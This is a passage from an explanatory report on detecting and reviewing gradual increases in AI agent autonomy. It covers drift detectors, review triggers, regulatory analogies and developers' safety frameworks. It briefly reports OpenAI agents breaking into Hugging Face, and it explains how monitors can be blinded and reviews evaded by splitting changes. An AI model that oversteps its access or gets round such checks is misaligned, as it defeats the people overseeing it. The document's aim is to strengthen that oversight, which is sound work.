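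Anthropic can't reliably group requests from customers' software into sessions, because the loop runs in the customer's code. If the helpdesk assistant handles a ticket in ten steps, the model's supplier receives at least ten separate requests, mixed with those from other tickets. A request may contain the history of its own run, but that history doesn't carry over when a later run continues from the notes file or when the refunds assistant takes over, perhaps using another company's model. The supplier also can't see whether an employee checks a reply after the model writes it. The helpdesk company can therefore measure how autonomous the whole system is much better than the supplier can.

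### Figures since February

Data from OpenAI show a similar gap between typical and heavy use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex ran for each user per day. On 11 June 2026, it ran for 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee who used it. At the 99th percentile, it ran for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That was nearly 88% more than in early April. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by roughly 25% among users in organisations and 50% among individual users, while the median user still ran Codex only intermittently.

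These totals combine agents that run at the same time, so they measure how much work is delegated, not how long any agent runs unwatched. But each agent probably gets less supervision as the number of agents grows. In one week, 28.6% of users inside OpenAI had at least five agents running at once at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, ranging from about five for novices to twelve for experts. If the helpdesk assistant starts taking more actions per instruction, the reason may therefore be that staff have learned to give better instructions.

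*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, reports 761 million model calls across 13 million sessions in June 2026 on GitHub Copilot, another coding product. That is about 59 calls per session, most of them triggered by a few user messages.

Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive runs, such as those in batch scripts. Anthropic's June study also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. The published figures are therefore least informative about runs with no person present.

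### Detecting a slow rise

Suppose the company approved change 6 when the assistant was sending 20% of replies without a click, and the share then rises by one percentage point a week. A rule that flags a five-point jump from one week to the next will never fire, even if the share reaches 100%.

A cumulative sum, a method that goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, adds up small excesses over time:

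S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − baseline − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the share in week *t*, the baseline is the approved 20%, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of low weeks doesn't offset a later rise. With *k* = 2 and an alarm when S reaches 15, the calculation goes as follows.

| Week | Share without approval | Share − 20 − 2 | S |
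|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24% | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 25% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 26% | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 27% | 5 | 15 |

The alarm fires in week 7. A fixed limit of 27% would have fired in the same week, but the cumulative sum is better at detecting a small, lasting rise. If the share stays at 24%, S gains two points a week and the alarm fires in week 8, while the fixed limit never fires. A single odd week at 30% raises S to only 8, and it returns to zero after four normal weeks. However, the cumulative sum misses a lasting rise to 22% because it is within the allowance.

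A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) chooses the threshold by running the detector on data from stable periods and taking the lowest one that keeps false alarms below a set rate.

The right setting also depends on volume. If the assistant sends 100 replies a week and the true share is 20%, the measured share will typically vary by about four points by chance. By a standard approximation, the settings above would then give a false alarm about once every five years. With 30 replies a week, they would give one about every 20 weeks. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because replies about the same problem tend to be alike. Tracking several measurements also increases the number of false alarms. If each of six measurements had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year,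 independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%.

The baseline is as important as the threshold. If the team resets the baseline each week to the previous week's share, the excess is always 1 − 2 = −1, and the alarm never fires. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift. An adjustable baseline makes sense for catching sudden faults, but a reviewer looking for unapproved autonomy wants to detect the drift. The baseline should therefore stay at the approved figure until somebody approves a new one.

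Researchers already use cumulative sums on running agents, mainly to catch runs that are going wrong, as in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). The same arithmetic works for autonomy, but an alarm shows only that a number has changed. Someone still has to find out whether staff saved new rules or customers just sent more delivery questions.

### Judging a sequence of actions

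Weekly totals can't show whether a particular series of actions was acceptable, such as reading one customer's account and then writing to another. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that judge each action in light of what the system has already done. Each policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's registered identity, *P* the steps it has taken so far, *s* the step it proposes to take next, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the next step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control uses only *A* and the type of action, so it can forbid all email but can't forbid email after certain data has been read.

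Suppose one policy scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive data the run has touched, and another gives a score that rises with the number of steps. The assistant has read order details graded 2 on a scale up to 5, and has taken five of its ten permitted steps. The scores for sending a reply are 0.4 and 0.5, which the policy software combines as

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

The company might require an employee's approval at that level. The formula treats the scores as independent probabilities, although both scales were chosen by judgement. Kaptein and colleagues regard calibrating them as an open problem.

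A simpler policy in the paper blocks any external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the run. If the company had enforced this rule for the helpdesk assistant at change 5, change 6 could not have taken effect until somebody altered the rule. The software would have kept in place the condition on which the earlier approval depended. At the start of each task, another policy compares a fingerprint of the agent's definition with the registered version. This would reveal a new tool or a changed prompt, but not a higher payment limit in the refunds team's system.

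If the helpdesk assistant reads restricted data and then delegates a task to another assistant, a policy can use the shared record Σ to take the earlier reading into account, even though each assistant stayed within its own permissions.

These policies can prevent a violation only if the software checks each step before it runs. A company that buys a product and receives only its logs can detect violations but not stop them. An agent that can write and run code might also bypass the check. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments, so they did not measure how many harmful sequences such policies would catch. A policy also catches only the sequences its writer anticipated, whereas a cumulative sum can flag an increase that nobody has explained yet.

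### The Agent Stability Index

A company could also combine many measurements into one number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index made up of twelve measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

C is the consistency of responses, T is the pattern of tool use, I is the coordination between agents, and B covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. Each is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index covers windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

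Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. Because the workflows were simulated, these results are not evidence of how often real systems drift.

The index also has a weakness for detecting a crossing, because it measures stability and not autonomy. Suppose a system starts using its tools in a completely different way, so that T falls to 0, while everything else stays the same. The index is then

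0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75

which is not below 0.75, so no alarm follows. In practice, such a change would probably lower the other scores a little as well. Human intervention is a problem too. Rath treats more frequent corrections as the ultimate sign of drift. If the helpdesk staff stop reading replies, they will make fewer corrections, and the index may suggest that the assistant is as stable as ever. The twelve measures would be more useful to a reviewer if the company tracked them separately, each with its own alarm.

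### Identifiers, logs and privacy

All of these methods need records that link each action to a run, and each run to whatever started it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues assess three ways to provide such information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They compare versions of each that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are, and consider the consequences for privacy and the concentration of power.

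An identifier is a label that shows which agent took part in an interaction. The payment system currently records only that the refunds assistant paid a refund. If the helpdesk assistant attached an identifier to the task and the refunds assistant passed it on, the payment record would also show where the request came from. An identifier for each run would make it easier to link requests, which Anthropic has found difficult, and a version number would show which release of the scaffolding was in use. But identifiers work only if every system in the chain passes them on, and a dishonest operator could remove or forge them.

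Logs raise more serious privacy concerns. The helpdesk's logs would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and the approval times would let managers monitor how fast each employee works. Kaptein and colleagues warn that the audit trail is itself a valuable asset that needs access controls and rules on how long to keep it.

A company can reduce the risk by recording only the time, tool, trigger, approver and identifier for each action. These records are enough to calculate most of the six measurements, but not to tell whether a refund was justified. Published datasets involve the same choice. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), TraceLab's collectors removed prompts, tool inputs and agent output before release. AgentLogs provides full logs of 635,886 coding-agent sessions on GitHub, so researchers can check what a developer asked for and what the agent did.

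Anthropic's February study protected privacy in another way. A model read the records, and the researchers saw only groups of similar actions. The study's software also removed any group that involved too few customers. This makes customers hard to identify, but it also keeps an unusual deployment out of the results, even if that deployment has become much more autonomous. Such filtering would not suit the helpdesk company's own records, because the company has only one system to watch.

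Most of the cost of monitoring comes from reading the logs. AgentLogs contains about 119 entries per session. At that rate, 1,000 tickets a week would produce about 119,000 entries, which would be cheap to store but far too many for a person to read. The company could calculate the measurements automatically and have an employee read the full record only for unusual runs, which would also limit how many people see customers' data.

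Without logs, an alarm is nearly useless because nobody can trace its cause. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Buyers can't assume that an agent provides suitable records. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in their index show users a summary of their reasoning but no detailed record of tool use.

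A company has a strong case for keeping a limited log of its own system, since it already holds the tickets and payment records. Identifiers that follow an agent from one company to another are harder to justify in every case. They would help trace a refund or a leak, but whoever collected them could also track much of what the agent's users do.

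## Deciding which changes need a new approval

An alarm or a failed test gives the company a reason to look at the helpdesk assistant again. Even without either, the company needs a rule for deciding whether a change the team proposes can go out as a routine release or needs a new approval.

### Comparing each version with the approved one

A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one can let through any amount of change if it comes in small enough steps. Suppose the company requires a new approval whenever the assistant's autonomy score, the sum of its five grades from code inspection, rises by three points or more. The approved baseline is release 0.

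| Change | Score | Rise since the previous version | Rise since release 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 0: summaries | 0 | – | – |
| 1: search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: customer accounts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: notes file | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: loop | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5: replies after a click | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6: routine replies without a click | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7: automatic start, weekly sample | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8: delegation to the refunds assistant | 4 | 0 | 4 |

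Between successive versions, the score never rises by more than two points, so the rule never fires. Against release 0, it fires at change 4. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the score of version *t*, and *b* is the version last approved, the two rules are

*s<sub>t</sub>* − *s<sub>t−1</sub>* ≥ 3 and *s<sub>t</sub>* − *s<sub>b</sub>* ≥ 3

The first puts no limit on the total, so five releases that each add two points would take a product from 0 to 10, the top of the scale, without a review.

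As in monitoring, the baseline *b* has to stay fixed until a named person approves the system as a whole. A routine code review doesn't count as approval. The company should also apply the rule to each grade separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in a total. For example, a team might move an application into a closed container, which lowers its score by two points, and in the same release remove the last human check, which raises it by two.

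Suppose the company reviews the assistant at change 4 and approves it. The new baseline has a score of 3, and the score is still only 4 after change 8, so the rule doesn't fire again. Lowering the threshold to one point would catch change 7, but changes 5, 6 and 8 don't move the score at all. Three more rules, which also compare the current version with the baseline, can catch them:

- **Combinations.** A review is due when the system first has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. This happens at change 5.
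- **Removed approvals.** A review is due when an action that needed a person's decision at the baseline no longer needs one. This happens at changes 6 and 7.
- **Borrowed permissions.** A review is due when the system can cause a new kind of action through another system. This happens at change 8, and would happen again if the refunds assistant gained the power to change bank details, even if the helpdesk team had released nothing.

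Together, the four rules require a review for changes 4 to 8 but not for changes 1 to 3. Exempting change 2 is debatable because that change gives the model access to private data. A company with medical or financial records would probably want to review it.

### Five kinds of trigger

Companies can also require a review when a system gains a new component, when a set time has passed, or after an incident. Each of these triggers has gaps, and a team can get around it by splitting a change.

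| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How splitting avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component: a new tool, credential, memory store, loop, delegate or model | Changes 1 to 5 and 8 | Changes 6 and 7, which add no component | Add a read-only tool, then give it a write function in an update |
| Score: a rise of a set number of points | Broad growth in autonomy, as at change 4 | Whatever the scale leaves out, as at changes 5, 6 and 8 | Take small steps, if the rule compares successive versions |
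| Combination: a listed set of features is present | Features that are dangerous together, as at change 5 | Dangerous single features, and combinations that nobody listed | Put the features in two systems that exchange tasks |
| Elapsed time: for example, every six months | Saved permissions, suppliers' new defaults and other changes without a release | Everything that happens between two reviews | Release the first part just after a review and the rest before the next |
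| Incident: a complaint, a wrong payment or a monitoring alarm | Problems that nobody anticipated | Harm that nobody reports | Divide one large refund into several that are too small to report |

Most teams that split changes do it because small releases are easier to test and undo, not to evade approval. The trigger for a new approval therefore has to work for an honest team that releases every week. Rules based on the size of a change work badly for such a team. A rule that checks whether the system has the three properties works better, because they are either present or not, however many releases it took to add them. But the rule has to cover the system's delegates too.

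A time limit is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything, so it is useful for catching forgotten permissions. But it is slow. If reviews happen every six months, a change made at a random time runs for an average of three months before anyone examines it. A system that handles 1,000 tickets a week would process about 13,000 in that time.

Incidents alone are a poor trigger for a new approval because some mistakes benefit the people they affect. For example, a customer who receives a refund that the company didn't owe is unlikely to complain.

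### Medical devices: changes in aggregate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had to decide when a series of small changes makes a new product. Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use.

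FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to software. It counts patches, bug fixes and tweaks as design changes and recommends roughly the following procedure.

1. The manufacturer assesses simultaneous changes one at a time and then in aggregate.
2. It compares the changed device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), however many changes it has made since.
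3. If the cumulative effect reaches the threshold, it submits a new 510(k). Otherwise, it documents the change.
4. Routine testing has to confirm a decision not to submit. An unexpected result reopens the decision, but good results don't remove the need for a submission if the risk assessment has already found one.
5. The next 510(k) also describes the smaller changes made since the last one, at the level of detail that the first submission used.

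The second step is the baseline rule. Without the fifth step, a reviewer applying that rule might see only the change that finally reached the threshold.

The guidance in effect also covers removed approvals, because a new submission is likely to be necessary if a change creates or alters a risk control that prevents significant harm. For the helpdesk assistant, the employee's click is a risk control, so change 6 would qualify if wrong replies could do enough harm. The FDA is concerned with injury and death. A helpdesk company would have to set its own threshold, such as a payment it can't recover.

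Improvements can also require a new approval. A manufacturer that changes a device to make it significantly safer will probably need a new 510(k). The same standard would apply to a company that replaces an employee's click with a better automatic check.

The FDA's system has two weaknesses that a company could easily copy. The manufacturer decides whether a change needs a submission, and the FDA may not see the reasoning unless an investigator asks for the records. The baseline also moves with every clearance. A new device can use a recently cleared one as its comparison, so a chain of comparisons can end far from anything that doctors have tested in patients. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, reached the US market through such a chain without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010. That was a failure of the rule for new devices, but the rule for changes also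 allows drift from one clearance to the next. A company can limit this drift by keeping the original approval on file and comparing the AI system with both that approval and the latest baseline at every review.

### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the August 2025 edition of its guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA asks for three parts:

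- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with acceptance criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The testing protocol compares each newly modified device with both the original and the last modified version. Comparing it with the original reveals accumulated drift, and comparing it with the last version helps show which change caused the drift. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.

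Several restrictions keep a plan from becoming a general permission to change the device. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and these changes must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If a later 510(k) uses the device for comparison, the manufacturer must use the version from before any changes made under the plan.

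The helpdesk company could use such a plan to let the team raise the limit on tool calls from ten to fifteen after a specified test. It shouldn't use one to let the team add categories of routine reply as needed, because that permission is open-ended and each new category removes another human check.

### Autonomous weapons: a review that may never happen

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) directly addresses tools that become autonomous. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the military puts it into service.

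A modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous needs this review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Because the modified weapon is compared with the version that was approved, small modifications should count together, although the directive has no explicit rule on cumulative changes. Commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. Similarly, a company could hold administrators who change an assistant's settings to the same rule as its developers.

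The directive's testing requirements suggest a precise way to describe removed approvals. After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must identify any new operating states that a software change creates. If the change alters how the weapon can move from one state to another, they may have to retest the whole system.

A reply from the helpdesk assistant has three states: drafted, approved and sent. Under change 5, the only route is

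drafted → approved → sent

Change 6 adds the route drafted → sent. The tools and states stay the same, so a list of either would not show the change, but a list of permitted transitions would. The company could require a review for every new transition that leads to an effect outside the company.

Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Defense Department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review, which had existed since 2012. This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or that the definitions and exemptions let programmes avoid it. Human Rights Watch also criticises the department's directive for its ambiguous key terms and its waivers. The 2023 text still lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's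 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions remain in dispute.

A company whose policy requires a new approval "when the system becomes an agent" would have the same difficulty. It should also record each decision that a change does not need a review, and the reason for it. The department's acquisition guidance must require something similar for exempt weapons. If a company has a hundred such decisions on file and no reviews, somebody should check whether the trigger works.

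### Aviation: the whole aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers may keep changing a design for decades after its first approval. Under the US changed product rule, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer that makes a significant change must normally show that the parts affected by the change meet current safety standards, instead of those that applied to the original design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must consider a change together with earlier relevant design changes when deciding whether it is significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the change invalidates the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification.

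The test of assumptions carries over well to AI systems, where a later release may remove the employee whose checks justified an earlier approval.

The rule did not prevent the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017 as another version of a 1960s design. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the function to low speeds, let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far, and stopped requiring one of the two kinds of sensor reading originally needed to activate it. The FAA staff who set pilot training requirements learned of the extension only after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

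In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, found that the changed product rule could handle separate changes but did not adequately address system integration, human factors or the cumulative effects of changes. The panel recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft.

Requiring a reviewer to consider earlier changes achieves little if the reviewer doesn't know about them. In software, this is partly easy to fix, because a program can compare the current code, settings and permissions with the approved baseline and send the reviewer every difference. The reviewer then doesn't have to rely on the team's description of its latest change.

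### What an approval record should contain

These comparisons require a written record of what the company approved. The table shows a possible record for the helpdesk assistant, which was approved at change 5.

| Field | Entry | Later changes outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the company answer customers' tickets | None |
| Permitted actions | Search help articles; read the account of the customer who wrote the ticket; write notes; send a reply after an employee's click | 6, 8 |
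| Limits | Ten tool calls per run; an employee starts each run; no tasks for other systems | 7, 8 |
| Grounds for approval | An employee reads every reply before it goes out | 6, 7 |
| Owner | The head of customer support | – |
| Expiry | After six months, or immediately if the model changes | – |
| Changes allowed without review | New help articles; spelling corrections in the instructions; up to fifteen tool calls per run, if 300 varied test tickets produce no unrequested action | – |

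The reasons for approving a system are more useful for detecting gradual change than its stated purpose, because every later change fits the purpose. Companies can easily leave these reasons out of the record because everybody involved knows them at the time. Two years later, a new product manager may see the click that confirms each action as a delay and have no way of knowing that somebody approved access to customer accounts because of that click.

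The record's owner should be someone who has to deal with the consequences of a mistake. If the product team owns the record, the people who want a change also decide whether it needs a review.

An expiry date needs a consequence, or people will ignore it. When an approval expires, any action that the assistant performs unattended could go back to needing a click until the owner renews it. This would harm customers less than stopping the assistant altogether. The record above contains no unattended replies, so the company might instead suspend the assistant's mail tool and have staff paste its drafts into the mail program, as they did before change 5.

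The test uses 300 tickets because, as calculated earlier, about 299 clean runs rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The company would probably want a stricter test for a change that could cause payments.

A written limit restricts the software only if the permission settings enforce it, and a program should regularly compare those settings with the record. Otherwise, the record may still list an employee as starting each run long after somebody has switched on automatic starts.

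### Autonomy certificates

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Feng and colleagues propose a more formal record, an autonomy certificate, which states the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer.

To obtain a certificate, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the certificate goes into its metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer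 then has to repeat the procedure.

The proposal avoids several of the problems above because it ties approval to one configuration, which makes the baseline explicit, and doesn't leave the decision to the developer. The metadata could also help with delegation. The refunds assistant could reject tasks from any system without a valid certificate, and the helpdesk team would then have to renew its own certificate before change 8 could work.

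But a reviewer needs to know more than the level of autonomy. After change 7, the staff are observers, which is already the highest level. Change 8 adds payments and would require a renewal, but the renewed certificate would state the same level. A reader would learn about the payments only if the certificate also listed the permitted actions.

Renewal is the weakest part of the proposal. The essay suggests a faster procedure for minor updates, based on the approval of the prior version. If the outside body checks only what has changed since the last renewal, a series of minor updates could add up to a major change, as the helpdesk releases did. The faster procedure would be safer if the body compared each update with the last version that went through the full procedure. The environment can also change without the developer's knowledge, as when the refunds team raises its payment limit,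 and then nobody would apply for a renewal.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes the certificates but reports no trial of them. They seem best suited to products that many companies buy, or to agents that work across company boundaries, because buyers can't inspect those systems. For a single internal helpdesk, an outside assessment after every new tool would probably cost more than it is worth, and a reviewer from another department could do most of the work.

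### The objection that reviews become routine

Many developers will object that frequent reviews either stop useful work or become a formality. Medical device manufacturers made the first of these objections with some success. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the FDA tried to update its guidance on changes in 2011, and industry claimed the new version would increase the number of submissions exponentially. Congress withdrew the guidance in 2012. The companies had an interest in the outcome, so their prediction isn't good evidence of the real burden, but the withdrawal shows that a rule that seems too demanding may not survive.

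The second complaint has some support from Anthropic's tester study, in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Those prompts came within a single session, though, and five reviews of the helpdesk assistant over several months are unlikely to tire anyone. But a large company with 200 such systems might have 1,000 reviews a year, or about four every working day, and these could well become routine if one person had to do them all.

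Reviewing every change is therefore a poor policy, even for a cautious company. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) similarly argue in *Update Opacity* that telling users about every update to an AI system overloads them, while telling them about none leaves them relying on experience with a system that now behaves differently. They propose thresholds for identifying the changes that matter to a particular group of users. For example, an employee who reads the weekly sample needs to know that a new model makes different mistakes, but not that the database is faster.

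A company can reduce the number of reviews by approving some changes in advance and by letting teams remove tools or permissions without asking. It can also make each review smaller. When a manufacturer wants to alter a change control plan, the FDA intends to focus on what has changed most. Similarly, the reviewer of change 6 could receive the full list of differences from the baseline but spend most of the time on unattended replies.

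The company could check whether reviews have become a formality by planting errors for reviewers to catch, as it might for the staff who approve replies. For example, it could submit a "performance improvement" that also removes an approval step, and see whether the reviewer notices the removal.

The company can also use the review period to collect evidence. While it considers change 6, the assistant can mark the replies it would have sent alone, and staff can continue to approve every reply. Two weeks of this, at 1,000 tickets a week, would show how often staff correct the marked replies. If staff approve them unread, the figure will be misleadingly low, so someone should carefully read a random sample before the company decides.

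## Model-level thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The helpdesk company's reviews cover its own product. The developer of the underlying model uses a separate procedure, called a frontier safety framework, to decide when a model could contribute to a catastrophe and needs stronger safeguards. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer tests its models against them.

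These frameworks concern much larger harms than a wrong refund. OpenAI's, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The frameworks still matter for systems that change gradually, because new scaffolding could give a released model an ability it lacked when its developer tested it.

A developer can account for the effect of scaffolding in two ways. It can test the model with the best scaffolding available and check that the measured capability stays below the threshold, but that result holds only until somebody builds better scaffolding that raises the capability to or above the threshold. It can also retest the model as scaffolding improves, but then it needs a rule for when to retest.

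### What starts a new assessment

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, whether or not they have changed. Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, or if it determines that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models do.

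Neither trigger mentions tools or scaffolding. If Anthropic gave a released model a much better agent loop, it could leave the analysis until the next Risk Report, up to six months later.

An earlier version of the policy had a trigger better suited to gradual change. From October 2024, Anthropic had to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Anthropic had extended this interval from three months to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). Because the six-month rule ran on calendar time, a team could not avoid it by making each improvement small. Anthropic dropped the rule when it rewrote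 the policy in February 2026, although the regular Risk Reports also follow a calendar schedule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to making new scaffolding an explicit trigger for assessment. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not yet addressed in a safeguards report. Its examples include agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and changes to an existing model's deployment, such as significant new features, that make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". New scaffolding can therefore require an assessment even if the model stays the same.

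A series of small features should count together, because the comparison is with the existing report rather than the previous release. But OpenAI sets no fixed date for checking whether the report still applies, so someone has to notice when it no longer does.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The company still applied the framework's thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

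Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. According to the company's web summary, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, its protocols should detect when a model reaches these levels, throughout the model's life. The previous version, from September 2025, called for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. That would cover a scaffolding upgrade only if the company counts what a model can do with new scaffolding as the model's own capability.

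### How the tests allow for tools

OpenAI's framework requires testers to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the best available scaffolding, the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolding keeps improving. It monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

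Some of OpenAI's threshold definitions include tools. A model can reach the Critical level for biology, the higher of two levels, if somebody can connect it to equipment and have it complete the production of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity "with the right tools and access". A later product that supplies those tools would not change this finding, because OpenAI already assumed them.

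Google DeepMind's 2025 framework took a similar approach. Testers added suitable scaffolding to the model so that the results would also cover systems people were likely to build with it.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises significant effort to investigate the case for risk but doesn't prescribe how to test a model with tools. The policy's first version called for a sixfold safety margin between tested models and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise margin. Davidson and colleagues estimate that some techniques applied after training could use up such a margin on their own.

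One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage because people rely on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Permissions and scaffolding provide the access, so a system could cross this threshold without any change to the model. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where models could influence the training of their successors.

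### Internal use and who decides

Developers often use new models and scaffolding before their customers do. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't cover every internal model, but they must cover any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use throughout. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review before internal deployment, and argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misaligned behaviour is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use than from customers' use.

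OpenAI's framework includes significant agents that only its own staff use. But according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring every run that used tools when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all use of Astra with tools.

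Under this rule, if an engineer gives a tool to an Astra process that had none, the process needs monitoring from then on, and nobody has to judge whether the change is significant. However, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

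Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments in 2025, specifically for models that could accelerate AI research.

At all three companies, their own staff decide whether a change matters. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. Anthropic requires an outside review only if the report is heavily redacted and covers models above the company's threshold for automated research, or if the trust asks for one.

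At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases about what the framework covers and recommends safeguards. Leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes much of the April update but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. The FDA's rule for modified devices has the same weakness, because the manufacturer decides whether a change needs a submission.

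### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

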